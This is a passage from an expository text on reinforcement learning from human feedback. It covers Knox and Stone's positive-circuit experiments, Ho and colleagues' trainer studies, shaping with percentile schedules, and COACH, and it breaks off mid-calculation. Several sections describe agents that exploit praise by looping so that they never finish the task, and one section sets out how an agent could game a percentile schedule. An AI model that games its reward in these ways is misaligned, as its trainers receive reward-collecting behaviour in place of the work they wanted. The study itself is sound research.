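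With γ at 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 attempts under any of the 19 reward models, which is the worst possible result. With γ at 0.99, the same happened under 18 of them. Yet all 19 models gave the agent more reward per attempt at a γ of 1 than at a γ of 0. The agents had learned to collect reward very well, and the best way to do so was to stay off the hilltop. Each of the five agents that Knox and Stone watched repeated roughly the same circuit of movements.

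The agents with a γ of 1 often did well for a while, but then their performance quickly collapsed, presumably once they had found a loop. A trainer who left after the early successes would have thought the training was complete.

The main weakness of this test is that the 19 people had trained TAMER agents, which have a γ of 0, so they had never seen a car circle to collect their praise. They might have changed their feedback if they had.

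### Live trainers at five discount factors

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained agents that were already using the discount factor under test. They needed an agent that would exploit the trainer's feedback almost immediately, since a slow learner might fail for other reasons. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, combines TAMER's model of the trainer with *value iteration*, a standard planning method. The agent has a map and knows where each move leads. Every 20 milliseconds it updates its value for every square on the map:

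V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted human reward for the move and s′ is the square it leads to. The agent makes about 40 rounds of these updates between moves, so it nearly always follows the plan it currently predicts will earn the most reward. If it fails at the task, the cause is the trainer's rewards and the discount factor, not slow learning.

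Knox and Stone recruited the trainers on Mechanical Turk to teach a small on-screen robot to find water as fast as possible. The map had 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 moves of about 0.8 seconds each. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Ten people trained at each of five discount factors (γ). After exclusions, 10 remained at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, and 7 each at 0.99 and 1.

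Success fell as γ rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the water all five times with a γ of 0.9 than with a γ of 0 (p = 0.03), and the difference was clearer with a γ of 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance. Afterwards, the researchers searched each of the 42 reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 (83%). (The paper's preview of its results gives 86.6%, which does not match this count.) An agent that planned with any of those 35 models and a γ of 1 would never go to the water.

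The groups were small, but the result agrees with the test on stored trainers, the arithmetic, and the trainers' feedback. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a more positive balance of feedback than any of the robots that did, so judging the training by how pleased the trainers seemed would have favored the robots that failed.

Trainers were less likely to give more reward than punishment at the higher discount factors. All ten did at a γ of 0, as did five of the eight at 0.7, but most trainers at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. One man whose robot had a γ of 0.9 wrote that the reward key got little response and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

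Knox and Stone think that some trainers adapted to the robot and that the generous ones failed. It is also possible that a robot going in circles makes more wrong moves, so it gets more punishment even from a trainer whose standards haven't changed. Even among trainers who gave mainly punishment, half left a positive circuit somewhere on the map, because a circuit depends on which moves earn praise and which earn punishment, rather than on the overall balance.

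### Short-sighted agents

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor (γ). Designers had used one for years, apparently without noticing the pattern. When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. In the projects that used human reward, Knox and Stone found values of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER. The agent built by Pilarski and others had a γ of 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and counted for only 13% of its full value (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

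That example shows that the effect of γ depends on the length of a step. An agent that takes one step a second with a γ of 0.99 still counts 90% of a reward ten seconds away, so it could easily get stuck repeating a loop that takes several seconds and earns praise.

A short-sighted agent makes more work for the trainer. An agent with a γ of 0 learns which move the trainer approves of in each place, but not the goal those moves serve. The trainer has to teach every stretch of the route, and what the agent learned may be useless if the route changes. A far-sighted agent could in principle work out the route from a single reward at the goal, and might find a better one than the trainer had in mind.

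### Tasks that never end

The other remedy is to let the agent keep earning reward after it reaches the goal. In a *continuing* task, the software moves the robot back to the start when it reaches the water, and the agent treats this as an ordinary move, with more reward to come. Finishing the route then gives it a chance to earn the same praise again.

In the 19-step route example, the trainer gives +1 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. If the task is continuing, an agent that walks the route over and over earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of 100 at a γ of 0.99. Shuffling back and forth still returns only about 50, so the agent walks the route.

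If a trainer gives k more reward on every step of a continuing task, the value of every plan rises by k/(1 − γ), so the best plan stays the best. In an episodic task, the extra reward adds more to plans that last longer, and a large enough k makes it best never to finish.

Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* first reported a test of this remedy, and their 2014 article gives the full results. They repeated the water task as a continuing one, with 107 trainers after exclusions. When the discount factor γ was below 1, success no longer depended on it, and the share of robots that reached the water five times was highest at a γ of 0.99. With a γ of up to 0.9, trainers whose feedback was more positive on balance now tended to have more successful robots, as one would expect. Knox and Stone describe the experiment as the first in which people successfully trained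 a far-sighted agent with live rewards.

The researchers then tested what the successful robots had learned by starting them from each of ten squares that were not on the shortest route. With a γ of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten. In a harder test, the researchers blocked the route two squares below the water. Nine of the 19 robots with a γ of 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. Some robots may have explored the extra squares more than others during training, which would affect the first test. The second test is better evidence that far-sighted robots can learn the goal as well as which moves to make, although about half failed it.

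### Where the second remedy fails

VI-TAMER updates every square on the map between moves, which is possible with 30 squares but not in a task with billions of states. Practical methods, including Q-learning, mostly update states close to where the agent is. Knox and Stone built a version of their agent with this limitation. It planned by simulating 40-step paths from its current square. In the continuing task with a γ of 0.99, the median VI-TAMER robot first reached the water after 70 moves, while the median robot with local planning took 250.

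They again blame generous rewards. Every square starts with a value of zero, and most rewards are positive, so squares the agent has visited look better than those it has not. The agent stays near the visited squares, updates their values more often, and becomes even less likely to leave. The trainer cannot help by rewarding the right moves near the water, because the agent never gets close enough to make them.

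Starting all the predictions high, which prevents accidental habits in a simple agent, would also make this agent explore. But Knox and Stone warn that a trainer would have to watch it try one bad move after another while it seemed to ignore all feedback. They suggest starting with a lower value, such as an estimate of the average reward, but did not test this.

Praise could also undo successful training. Some local planners completed the route in the fewest possible moves early in training. Seven of the nine that did so in the episodic task later went back to a longer route, compared with four of the 11 in the continuing task. With so few planners, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suspect that trainers became more generous after a perfect run, which would do more damage in an episodic task.

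Another experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic task without the pit, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the robot could end the punishment only by reaching the water. The pit gave the robot a quicker way to end it. Robots with local planning and robots with full planning both generally did better when the task was continuing, although the advantage was clear only for full planning. In the episodic task, the robots with local planning did better than those with full planning. Knox and Stone think this was because weaker planners are less likely to find a positive circuit.

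They advise using short-sighted agents in current applications and reserving far-sighted agents and continuing tasks for research until someone solves the local planning problem.

### Praise as pay or as a message

People may leave positive circuits in their feedback because they mean praise as a message rather than an incentive. Ho and colleagues compare teachers who use rewards as incentives, so that the right behaviour earns the most reward, with teachers who use them to tell the learner "that was right" or "that was wrong" and expect it to understand.

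Each way of teaching suits a different learner. The reward-maximising learner adds up discounted reward, as Q-learning does. The message-reading learner assigns a probability to every complete policy the teacher might have in mind, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each piece of feedback. It then takes the action most likely to be right. Advise is similar, but it assigns probabilities to separate actions instead of whole policies.

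To find out which kind of learner people teach for, Ho and colleagues drew a garden of three squares by three. A dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. The path between them takes four moves, two up the left side and two along the top. The other four squares are flowerbeds. In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece, which covered every possible move. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, no response and praise, to a few treats (+1). They also answered questions about whether a dog would accept certain mixtures of punishment and reward, such as two scoldings followed by four praises.

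Based on these responses, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop that would give a dog a net positive reward. One loop took the dog up the path, down through the flowerbeds and back to the start, for an average reward of +1.20 a lap. People punished the dog for entering the flowerbeds, but they praised it for leaving and for walking up the path again, which gave it a reason to go back in.

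These people's responses averaged −0.03 over all 24 moves, which is almost exactly neutral. A positive bias makes positive circuits more likely, but trainers without one can create them too.

The responses fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people judged whether each move was correct, praising steps towards the house and punishing steps away from it. Sixteen judged where the dog ended up, and praised it for stepping onto any path square, even in the wrong direction. With the second kind of trainer, a dog can earn praise on every step by pacing between two path squares. Knox and Stone's continuing task would help little, because walking to the house would earn hardly more per step than pacing. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody has tested the combination.

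Ho and colleagues tested whether people would be more careful with biscuits than with kind words, since biscuits are more obviously a reward. They gave 40 people a scale of physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a scale of scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second created loops that an agent could repeat for a net gain in reward.

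### What trainers do when a learner takes advantage

A trainer who judges one move by each of 24 dogs never sees a dog go round in circles, so in the next experiments each person trained a single dog over several "days". The dog followed a script in which it appeared to improve until it walked the path perfectly, and then on a later day it walked the loop through the flowerbeds. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports that after two perfect days the loop still earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of 37 trainers gave it a positive total. After seven perfect days, in a group of 41, the average was 0.19, not clearly different from zero.

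Ho and colleagues emphasise that praise for correct steps along the path never disappeared. On the last test it was still about 0.4, close to the "praise" mark on the slider. But it had fallen steadily, and the loop had lost most of its value, so this experiment supports their view less strongly than the first. People do seem to phase out praise once a pupil has learned the lesson, though slowly. The scripted dog also gave them no reason to do it faster, since it walked the loop only once.

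The strongest evidence comes from three studies, with 180 people in each, in which the learner actually responded to feedback. Each person trained one of six learners for ten days, and each day ended when the learner reached the house or had made ten moves. Two of the learners interpreted feedback as messages. The other four maximised reward, and differed in whether they could plan and whether they had low or high expectations of squares they had not tried.

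People taught all six learners to keep to the path. They also taught the message-reading learners to go into the house, but had much less success with the reward-maximising ones, which tended to stay on the path and collect praise. In simulations, however, all six eventually learned the task from a teacher who rewarded only the last step into the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path.

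The trainers did not cut their praise when a learner exploited it. In the first study, learners that maximised reward received as much praise for correct steps along the path as learners that read messages. Among the reward-maximising learners, those that could plan exploited the praise best, yet they received slightly more of it than those that learned by trial and error (about 0.05 more on the scale from −1 to 1). In the second study, the learners made no random moves, so their intentions were easier to see, but the trainers still did not cut their praise. They gave the reward-maximising learners somewhat more praise for steps nearer the house.

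The third study replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The only feedback was praise and scolding, and the results were similar. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a belief specific to dogs, though Alex was also a cartoon.

This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers turned negative at high discount factors. The difference may be partly due to what the researchers counted. Ho and colleagues looked at responses to the same correct steps, while Knox and Stone looked at the balance of all feedback, which becomes more negative when an agent makes more mistakes. Failures were also more obvious in the water task, where a robot could circle for the whole session. In the garden, a dog that paced up and down the path was still keeping out of the flowerbeds, and it soon returned to the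 start when a new day began.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. A simpler explanation also fits their results: people mean to provide incentives but design them badly. To spot a loop that yields net reward, a trainer must add up rewards over several moves, and even experts overlook such loops in reward functions they have had time to check. A trainer who sees a dog pacing may not realise that praise is the cause, and may give more of it to encourage the dog to go on. The experiments cannot easily distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same feedback. The distinction matters less for designing an agent, because in either case the agent learns better by treating praise as a judgement of its last move than by trying to collect as much praise as possible.

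### What animal training predicts

Animals sometimes exploit the way they are rewarded. Hakai Magazine's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* describes a dolphin at the Marine Life Oceanarium who could exchange litter from her enclosure for fish. She got as much fish for a small piece as for a large one. She began hiding litter under a rock when no trainer was around, then brought small pieces to the trainers whenever she saw them. The trainers took a while to work out what she was doing.

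Kelly's scheme was not quite a positive circuit, because she used up her litter as she traded it, whereas an agent in a loop can return to the same state and collect the same praise without end. But her trainers had made a similar mistake by rewarding the number of deliveries when they presumably wanted a clean pool. The story also suggests that at least one animal could put off a reward to earn more later, although it comes from a magazine and relies on people's interpretation of her motives.

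Animal training predicts harm from continuing to reward a step that the learner has already mastered, not from generous rewards in themselves. Rosales-Ruiz wants the learner to earn rewards at a high rate. When Skinner's dog is ready to walk towards the cupboard, the trainer stops clicking for merely facing it, so the dog gains nothing by turning away and back again. Skinner's method removes each such loop as the criterion rises, but Ho and colleagues' trainers kept rewarding the early steps.

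A pet may also be less vulnerable than a far-sighted agent when its owner makes this mistake. It eventually gets full, and it may have its own reasons to finish, such as a warm house at the end of the path, which Ho and colleagues left out of their models. And if a one-second delay weakens a reward, as it did for Browne's dogs, a biscuit several steps away may have little effect on what a dog does now. In that respect a dog would be more like an agent with a low discount factor. These are inferences, and the last is the least certain, because a dog could have trouble connecting a late reward with an action and still care about future rewards.

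Ho and colleagues suggest another possibility, that dogs and children also read praise as a message. They think this likely because people successfully taught the learners that read praise this way. They add that dogs, unlike wolves, respond to signs that someone intends to communicate, such as eye contact. However, their experiments had no real pupils, and they leave open whether children learn to exploit loops in their parents' praise. An experimenter could test this in dogs by giving a biscuit for each step up a path and nothing for a step back, then counting how many dogs ever went indoors.

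## Raising the standard step by step

The trainers in Ho and colleagues' study kept praising steps that the dog had already mastered. Animal trainers avoid this by raising the criterion for a reward. A good criterion is close enough to the learner's present behaviour that the learner often meets it, but high enough that only the better attempts earn a reward.

If the trainer raises the criterion too fast, the learner stops earning rewards and loses what it has already learned. Raising it too slowly gives the learner so much reward for an early approximation that it has no reason to change. *Is it time to adjust your criteria for reinforcement?*, a post on the animal-training blog Stale Cheerios, describes an animal that backs up four steps in a straight line but veers off at an angle on the last few when the trainer asks for six. A trainer who accepts the six crooked steps may teach it to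 back up crookedly. The post recommends returning to four straight steps and then trying five.

### How quickly to tighten

Trainers mostly learn the right pace through practice. Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, compared three paces, with 54 students as the learners. Each student clicked on a blank screen to find a hidden circle with a radius of 100 pixels. At first, any click within 400 pixels of its centre produced a pleasant tone, and any other click an unpleasant one. Each rewarded click then shrank the rewarded area, which matched the target after ten rewards. Its radius after n rewards was

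r(n) = 400 − 300 × (1 − e^(bn)) / (1 − e^(10b))

The number b controls how quickly the area shrinks. With b at −0.3, the area shrinks quickly at first and has a radius of 155 pixels after five rewards. With b at 0.3, it shrinks slowly at first and still has a radius of 345 pixels after five rewards. With b close to 0, the radius falls by 30 pixels with each reward and is 250 pixels after five.

Every student did 15 rounds at each pace. A round ended after ten clicks in a row on the target, or after 50 clicks in all. Rounds took 23.4 clicks on average when the area shrank quickly at first, 25.5 when it shrank steadily, and 27.3 when it shrank slowly at first.

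This is weaker support for impatient trainers than it seems, because the area shrank only after a success and so could not get far ahead of a student who kept missing, whereas a human trainer can raise the criterion after any attempt. The students could also go back to the spot where they had last heard the pleasant tone, which is easier than repeating a movement. The area never grew back, and Berardi and colleagues acknowledge that a shaping procedure should react when a learner gets worse and that theirs can't.

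### The percentile schedule

A *percentile schedule* can move the criterion in both directions, because it compares each response with the learner's own recent ones. Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, credit the psychologist John Platt with the first such schedules, in 1973. The trainer chooses w, the share of responses to reward, and m, the number of recent responses to remember. A response earns a reward if it beats the k-th lowest of the last m, where

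k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

The m remembered responses divide the scale into m + 1 intervals. If the learner's behaviour is steady, the next response is equally likely to fall into any of them. Since m + 1 − k intervals lie above the k-th lowest response, the chance of a reward is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). Setting this equal to w gives the formula.

Suppose a trainer is teaching a dog to jump higher up a wall, as Skinner taught Agnes, and wants to reward half of its jumps, comparing each with the previous nine. Then k is 10 × 0.5, or 5, and a jump must beat the fifth lowest of the nine, which is their median. If the nine jumps reached 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 centimetres, the criterion is 60. A jump of 68 earns food and replaces the oldest in the list. If the oldest was the 40, the criterion rises to 65. If the dog then tires and manages only 48 and 52, and these replace the 75 and the 80,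 the criterion automatically falls to 55.

The trainer still has to choose w. Agnew (1988), in *The Effects of Feedback and Performance of the Shapee*, cites earlier work that recommends rewarding 70–80% of responses during shaping, whereas Galbicka and colleagues rewarded a third. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Assume that the heights of the jumps follow a bell curve and that each reward moves the dog's average jump a fixed fraction of the way towards the rewarded jump. A policy-gradient agent that draws its actions from a bell curve learns in this way. Its progress per jump is then proportional to w multiplied by the amount by which rewarded jumps exceed the average:

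| Share of jumps rewarded | Average rewarded jump, in standard deviations above the mean | Progress per jump |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Rewarding half the jumps gives the fastest progress, although rewarding a third is nearly as fast. The calculation leaves out extinction, in which a behavior fades when it goes unrewarded. That is a reason to reward a dog more often than an agent that learns nothing from the absence of feedback.

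With nine remembered responses, the trainer can set the reward rate only in steps of 10%, and with fewer the steps are larger. A very long memory includes behaviour the learner no longer shows, so the criterion lags behind the learner's current performance.

### Rats that worked harder for the same food

Galbicka and colleagues tested a percentile schedule on 30 rats. In each trial, a rat pressed a left-hand lever as many times as it liked, then pressed a right-hand lever to end the trial. At first, the apparatus gave a food pellet after a third of the trials, whatever the rat had done, and the average run on the left lever was about three presses. The researchers then set a target of 12. A run earned a pellet if it was closer to 12 than about two thirds of the runs from the last 24 trials that fell on the same side of 12. The average run rose to about ten presses, and 29 of the 30 rats ended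 up near the target.

The rats gained nothing overall by pressing more. The schedule still rewarded about one trial in three, each pellet took more presses, and pellets generally came more slowly. Galbicka and colleagues point out that if the rats had responded only to their overall rate of reward, their runs would have stayed short. Instead, the rats responded to the difference in reward between one run and the next, so they look more like agents with a low discount factor than far-sighted ones.

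A far-sighted agent that kept track of its recent responses could exploit such a schedule. With nine remembered responses and w at 0.5, it could improve slightly on each of 100 attempts, then drop back to where it started and repeat. The first five attempts after each drop would earn nothing, and the other 95 would be rewarded. A trainer who raised the criterion exactly as the rule prescribes would therefore create a positive circuit. This follows from the arithmetic but needs testing on a real agent.

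Percentile schedules also work in two dimensions. *Percentile schedules to shape touchscreen response locations in cynomolgus macaques* (2026) reports five experiments in which the schedules moved the monkeys' touches towards or away from an invisible target, with rewards as the only cue.

In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka recommends percentile schedules for treating people because the schedules would make different trainers more consistent while still adapting to each individual. Experiments that compare a person with a percentile schedule in shaping the same behaviour are hard to find, so nobody can say whether the schedule would do better than a skilled trainer, or by how much. A percentile schedule also needs a numerical score for every response, whereas a person can shape a glance that no instrument records.

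### Where lay trainers set the bar

Agnew reports an unpublished 1986 experiment in which untrained students, given minimal instructions, tried to shape the behavior of a computer animal called Sidney Slug. Sidney crossed a screen in short moves that could point anywhere from straight up to straight down, and the students had to get it to move straight to the right by pressing a single key to reward it. They rewarded 43% of Sidney's moves, and only 24% of the students succeeded. The success rate was low partly because the program's designers had written it so that shaping required a reward for more than 67% of moves.

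Another group of students in that experiment was told to reward 70–80% of moves but got no feedback on how they were doing. They tended to reward moves within about 30 degrees of the target and ignore the rest, rather than starting with what Sidney could already do and tightening the criterion from there. The 30-degree standard was too high early in training, when Sidney moved in all directions.

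Agnew's own experiment tested whether 200 students would lower the criterion when Sidney got worse. All were told to reward 70–80% of moves. For most students, the program made Sidney deteriorate for six moves during its second crossing. In one version, each move was 15 degrees further off than the last. In the other, Sidney's direction worsened by 20 degrees and stayed there. Students who got no feedback on their reward rate rewarded about 60% of moves during the first crossing, but 19% of the worse moves in the first version and 20% in the second. Students who got feedback rewarded between 19% and 44% of the worse moves, while comparable students whose Sidney did not deteriorate rewarded 70–73% at the same point.

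Agnew concludes that the students failed to lower the criterion as good shaping requires. But a percentile schedule would also withhold reward from any move worse than everything in its memory, so a long, steady decline would earn nothing. Once Sidney settled at a lower level, the schedule would eventually reward some of those moves, but six moves gave the students little chance to do the same. The experiment also could not show whether withholding reward did harm, because the program had fixed Sidney's moves in advance.

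### The same step, praised or punished

Many of Sidney's trainers seem to have applied one standard throughout. Knox and colleagues expected people who train agents to reward improvement instead. They compared this to how people treat schoolchildren. Nobody punishes a bright ten-year-old for not knowing calculus, or keeps praising a teenager for long division.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested this expectation with its scripted virtual dog. Participants from Mechanical Turk had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

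After every step, the participant moved a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The dog behaved according to its label for two walks. On the third walk every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback for its first step.

| The dog's first two walks | Mean feedback for the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
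| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback in the "bad" group was significantly higher than in either of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. All the participants judged the same step from the same square, so the dog's history must explain the difference. The labels probably made the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary training, where a trainer has to work out how good the agent is by watching it. This may partly explain why Sidney's trainers, who saw only a series of erratic moves, showed less sign of adjusting their standard.

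### How a moving standard misleads a reward model

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its present policy. This differs from the Q in Q-learning, which assumes that the agent acts as well as it can afterwards. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one:

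V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0 to the trainer, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage will respond like this:

| What the dog nearly always does | Feedback for crossing the green | Feedback for the detour | Feedback for the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the green | 0 | +6 | +10 |
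| Takes the detour | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the shortest route | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The trainer shapes the dog's behavior, in Skinner's sense, by praising the detour while it is an improvement and punishing it once the dog can do better. A percentile schedule with w set to 0.5 uses a cruder version of the same comparison, rewarding any behavior that is better than the learner's recent median.

TAMER can't adjust to such a trainer, because it predicts one fixed amount of feedback for each action in each state. Suppose a TAMER dog that usually crosses the green tries the detour, gets +6 and learns to predict 6. Once the detour becomes a habit, the trainer stops responding to it, so the prediction stays at 6. If the dog then tries the shortest route and gets +4, it goes back to the detour. The trainer raised the criterion correctly, but the agent still got stuck at an early approximation because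 TAMER compared feedback given by two different standards.

Knox and colleagues recommend learning rules that give more weight to recent feedback, as TAMER's own rule does. This helps if the trainer starts to punish the detour or reward it less, but not if the trainer stops giving feedback.

The COACH paper describes a similar failure on a real robot. The researchers trained a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier totals that it lowered the robot's predicted reward for staying still below its predicted reward for driving.

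### COACH

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) doesn't store predictions of feedback. It uses each piece of feedback to change the policy directly, by a policy-gradient rule. Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy, and ρ for the total discounted reward the agent can expect. An established theorem gives the direction in which changing θ raises ρ fastest:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

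The first sum is over states and the second over actions. The weight d(s) reflects how often the agent visits the state, with later visits counting for less, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. An agent can't try every action at once, but it already takes each action with probability π(s, a). Dividing by that probability therefore makes the updates correct on average:

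θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, and f is a number whose average is Q(s, a). The rule still works if f falls short of Q by the same amount, v(s), for every action in a state. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so any change to them adds up to zero, and v(s) cancels:

Σ ∇π(s, a) v(s) = v(s) × ∇(1) = 0

V(s) is one such amount, so f can be the advantage. In an ordinary *actor-critic* program, an actor chooses actions and a critic uses the task's reward to estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback as f.

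The dog that was stuck on the detour now starts to learn the shortest route. Taking the detour earns 0 and leaves its behavior unchanged, while trying the shortest route earns +4 and makes the dog more likely to choose it again. Once the dog has adopted that route, the trainer can stop responding and the dog will keep using it.

The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only three. For one of the two that TAMER failed to learn, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it a large reward. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to follow.

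COACH succeeded here partly because, separately from its use of the advantage, it credited earlier actions, giving less credit to those further in the past. The credit halved about every half a second for an ordinary reward, but took almost four minutes to halve for the large reward. TAMER's window was only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it could not credit the whole journey to the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so a lay trainer might do worse.

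### What COACH expects of a trainer

The researchers proved that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals Q or the advantage on average. To give such feedback exactly, a trainer would have to know the agent's policy and predict where each action will lead, including the agent's later mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that in practice trainers can only estimate the policy from what the agent does.

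Some errors in that estimate do limited harm. A trainer who hasn't noticed that the dog has improved will praise it too warmly, but if the extra praise is the same for every action in a given state, it cancels like any other v(s). Because it cancels only on average, an agent can still drift into a habit by luck, as it can with constant reward.

The results for the "alright" dogs are the clearest evidence against treating feedback as the advantage. Those dogs did on the third walk what they had done on the first two, so the advantage of their first step was about zero, yet their average feedback was −18.3. That was even lower than the average for the "good" dogs, whose performance had declined, although the difference could easily be chance. Perhaps the participants lost patience with a fault they had already punished twice, or judged the step partly by the shortest route and partly by the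 dog's past.

Whether this would harm a COACH agent depends on feedback that the experiment did not collect. The shift would cancel out if the participants would have marked down every first step by the same amount. But if they were punishing repetition itself, a bored trainer could drive an agent off the best route after it had settled on it.

In Ho and colleagues' garden experiments, by contrast, trainers still praised correct steps after seven perfect days, when the advantage of those steps was close to zero. In a COACH agent, this praise would mostly strengthen steps that were already right.

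A changing standard also raises a problem for programs that add human feedback to a task's own reward. The classical guarantee for reward shaping is that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma explains that this guarantee covers signals that follow a fixed rule. Researchers do not yet know how fast the signal can change without destabilizing learning.

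## Silence, tiring trainers and attention for bad behaviour

A trainer who rewards improvement has less to respond to as the learner gets better, and may eventually stop giving feedback. Other trainers fall silent because they are bored, have looked away or have left the room. The learner gets the same silence in every case, and what it does next depends on how it learns.

### When the food stops

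When the food stops, a dog that used to get some for every touch of the cupboard handle usually gives up fairly soon, while one that got it for only some touches keeps going longer. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement effect*. In his 1951 article, Skinner wrote that some laboratory schedules could sustain an animal's behaviour at full strength for many hours, and he compared some of them to gambling devices. His hopping pigeon, which kept going so long without food, had also been fed only now and then.

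One explanation is that occasional reward is hard to tell apart from no reward. If each touch has a one in ten chance of earning food, a dog has a 35% chance of getting nothing for its next ten touches. The chance of an unbroken run without food falls below 5% only after 29 touches. A dog that has been fed for every touch can detect the change after a single unrewarded one.

Animal research therefore predicts that a trainer who rewards now and then will leave a more lasting habit than one who rewards every time and then quits. A simple learning agent should instead keep the habit longer if it was rewarded every time. Suppose the robot at the junction uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and counts silence as a reward of zero. The value of turning left climbs close to 1 if the trainer rewards every left turn, but hovers around 0.1 if the trainer rewards one in ten. Once the trainer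 leaves, each left turn cuts the value by 10%, so a value close to 1 takes 22 unrewarded turns to fall to 0.1. The update rule stores only a running average, not how irregular the rewards were. An agent with a memory for past rewards could behave more like the dog.

### What a zero could mean

TAMER ignores silence, so it avoids this decay. VI-TAMER, the planning version, counts an unrewarded step as zero. The effect of an accidental reward therefore fades, but so does a good habit that the trainer no longer praises.

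Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, object that a reward of zero is ambiguous. An agent could repeat the action, because zero beats −1, or try another that might earn +1. The right response depends on the trainer. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest, so their silence means that the dog was wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence means that the dog was right.

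Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people train a cartoon dog to chase rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers then checked whether each trainer had responded to more than half of the dog's right moves and more than half of its wrong ones.

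| What the trainer mostly did | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Mechanical Turk (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to right and wrong moves | 41% | 86% |
| Rewarded right moves, ignored wrong ones | 55% | 11% |
| Punished wrong moves, ignored right ones | 3% | 1% |
| Seldom responded | 1% | 2% |

The two groups differ so much partly because the researchers recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training groups, including one devoted to positive reinforcement. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to reward right moves and ignore wrong ones. Trainers who mainly punish were rare everywhere. For most lay trainers, then, silence either means "wrong" or has no consistent meaning.

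Some people on Mechanical Turk trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but the agent's appearance did not significantly affect how they gave feedback. When the dog yelped at each punishment, 24% of sessions fell into the reward-only group, compared with 10–14% without the yelp. Loftin and colleagues' statistical tests do not support their conclusion that such details influence trainers, because the differences could easily be due to chance.

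### Working out the trainer's habits

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after judging a move right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after judging it wrong with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

- after a right move: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong move: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose ε is 0.05. A trainer who mainly rewards might have a μ⁺ of 0.1 and a μ⁻ of 0.9, and would be silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. For a trainer who mainly punishes, the two percentages swap. A trainer who responds to nearly everything, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ both at 0.1, is silent after 10% of right moves and 10% of wrong ones, so the silence gives no information about whether a move was right.

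An agent can work out which kind of trainer it has from any situation in which it already knows the right move. Let the robot start by thinking the three kinds equally likely, and let it know that left is right at one junction. It turns left and gets a reward. The next time it turns right, and the trainer does nothing. To update its beliefs, it multiplies the probabilities of these two events for each kind of trainer:

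- mainly rewards: 0.855 × 0.86 = 0.735
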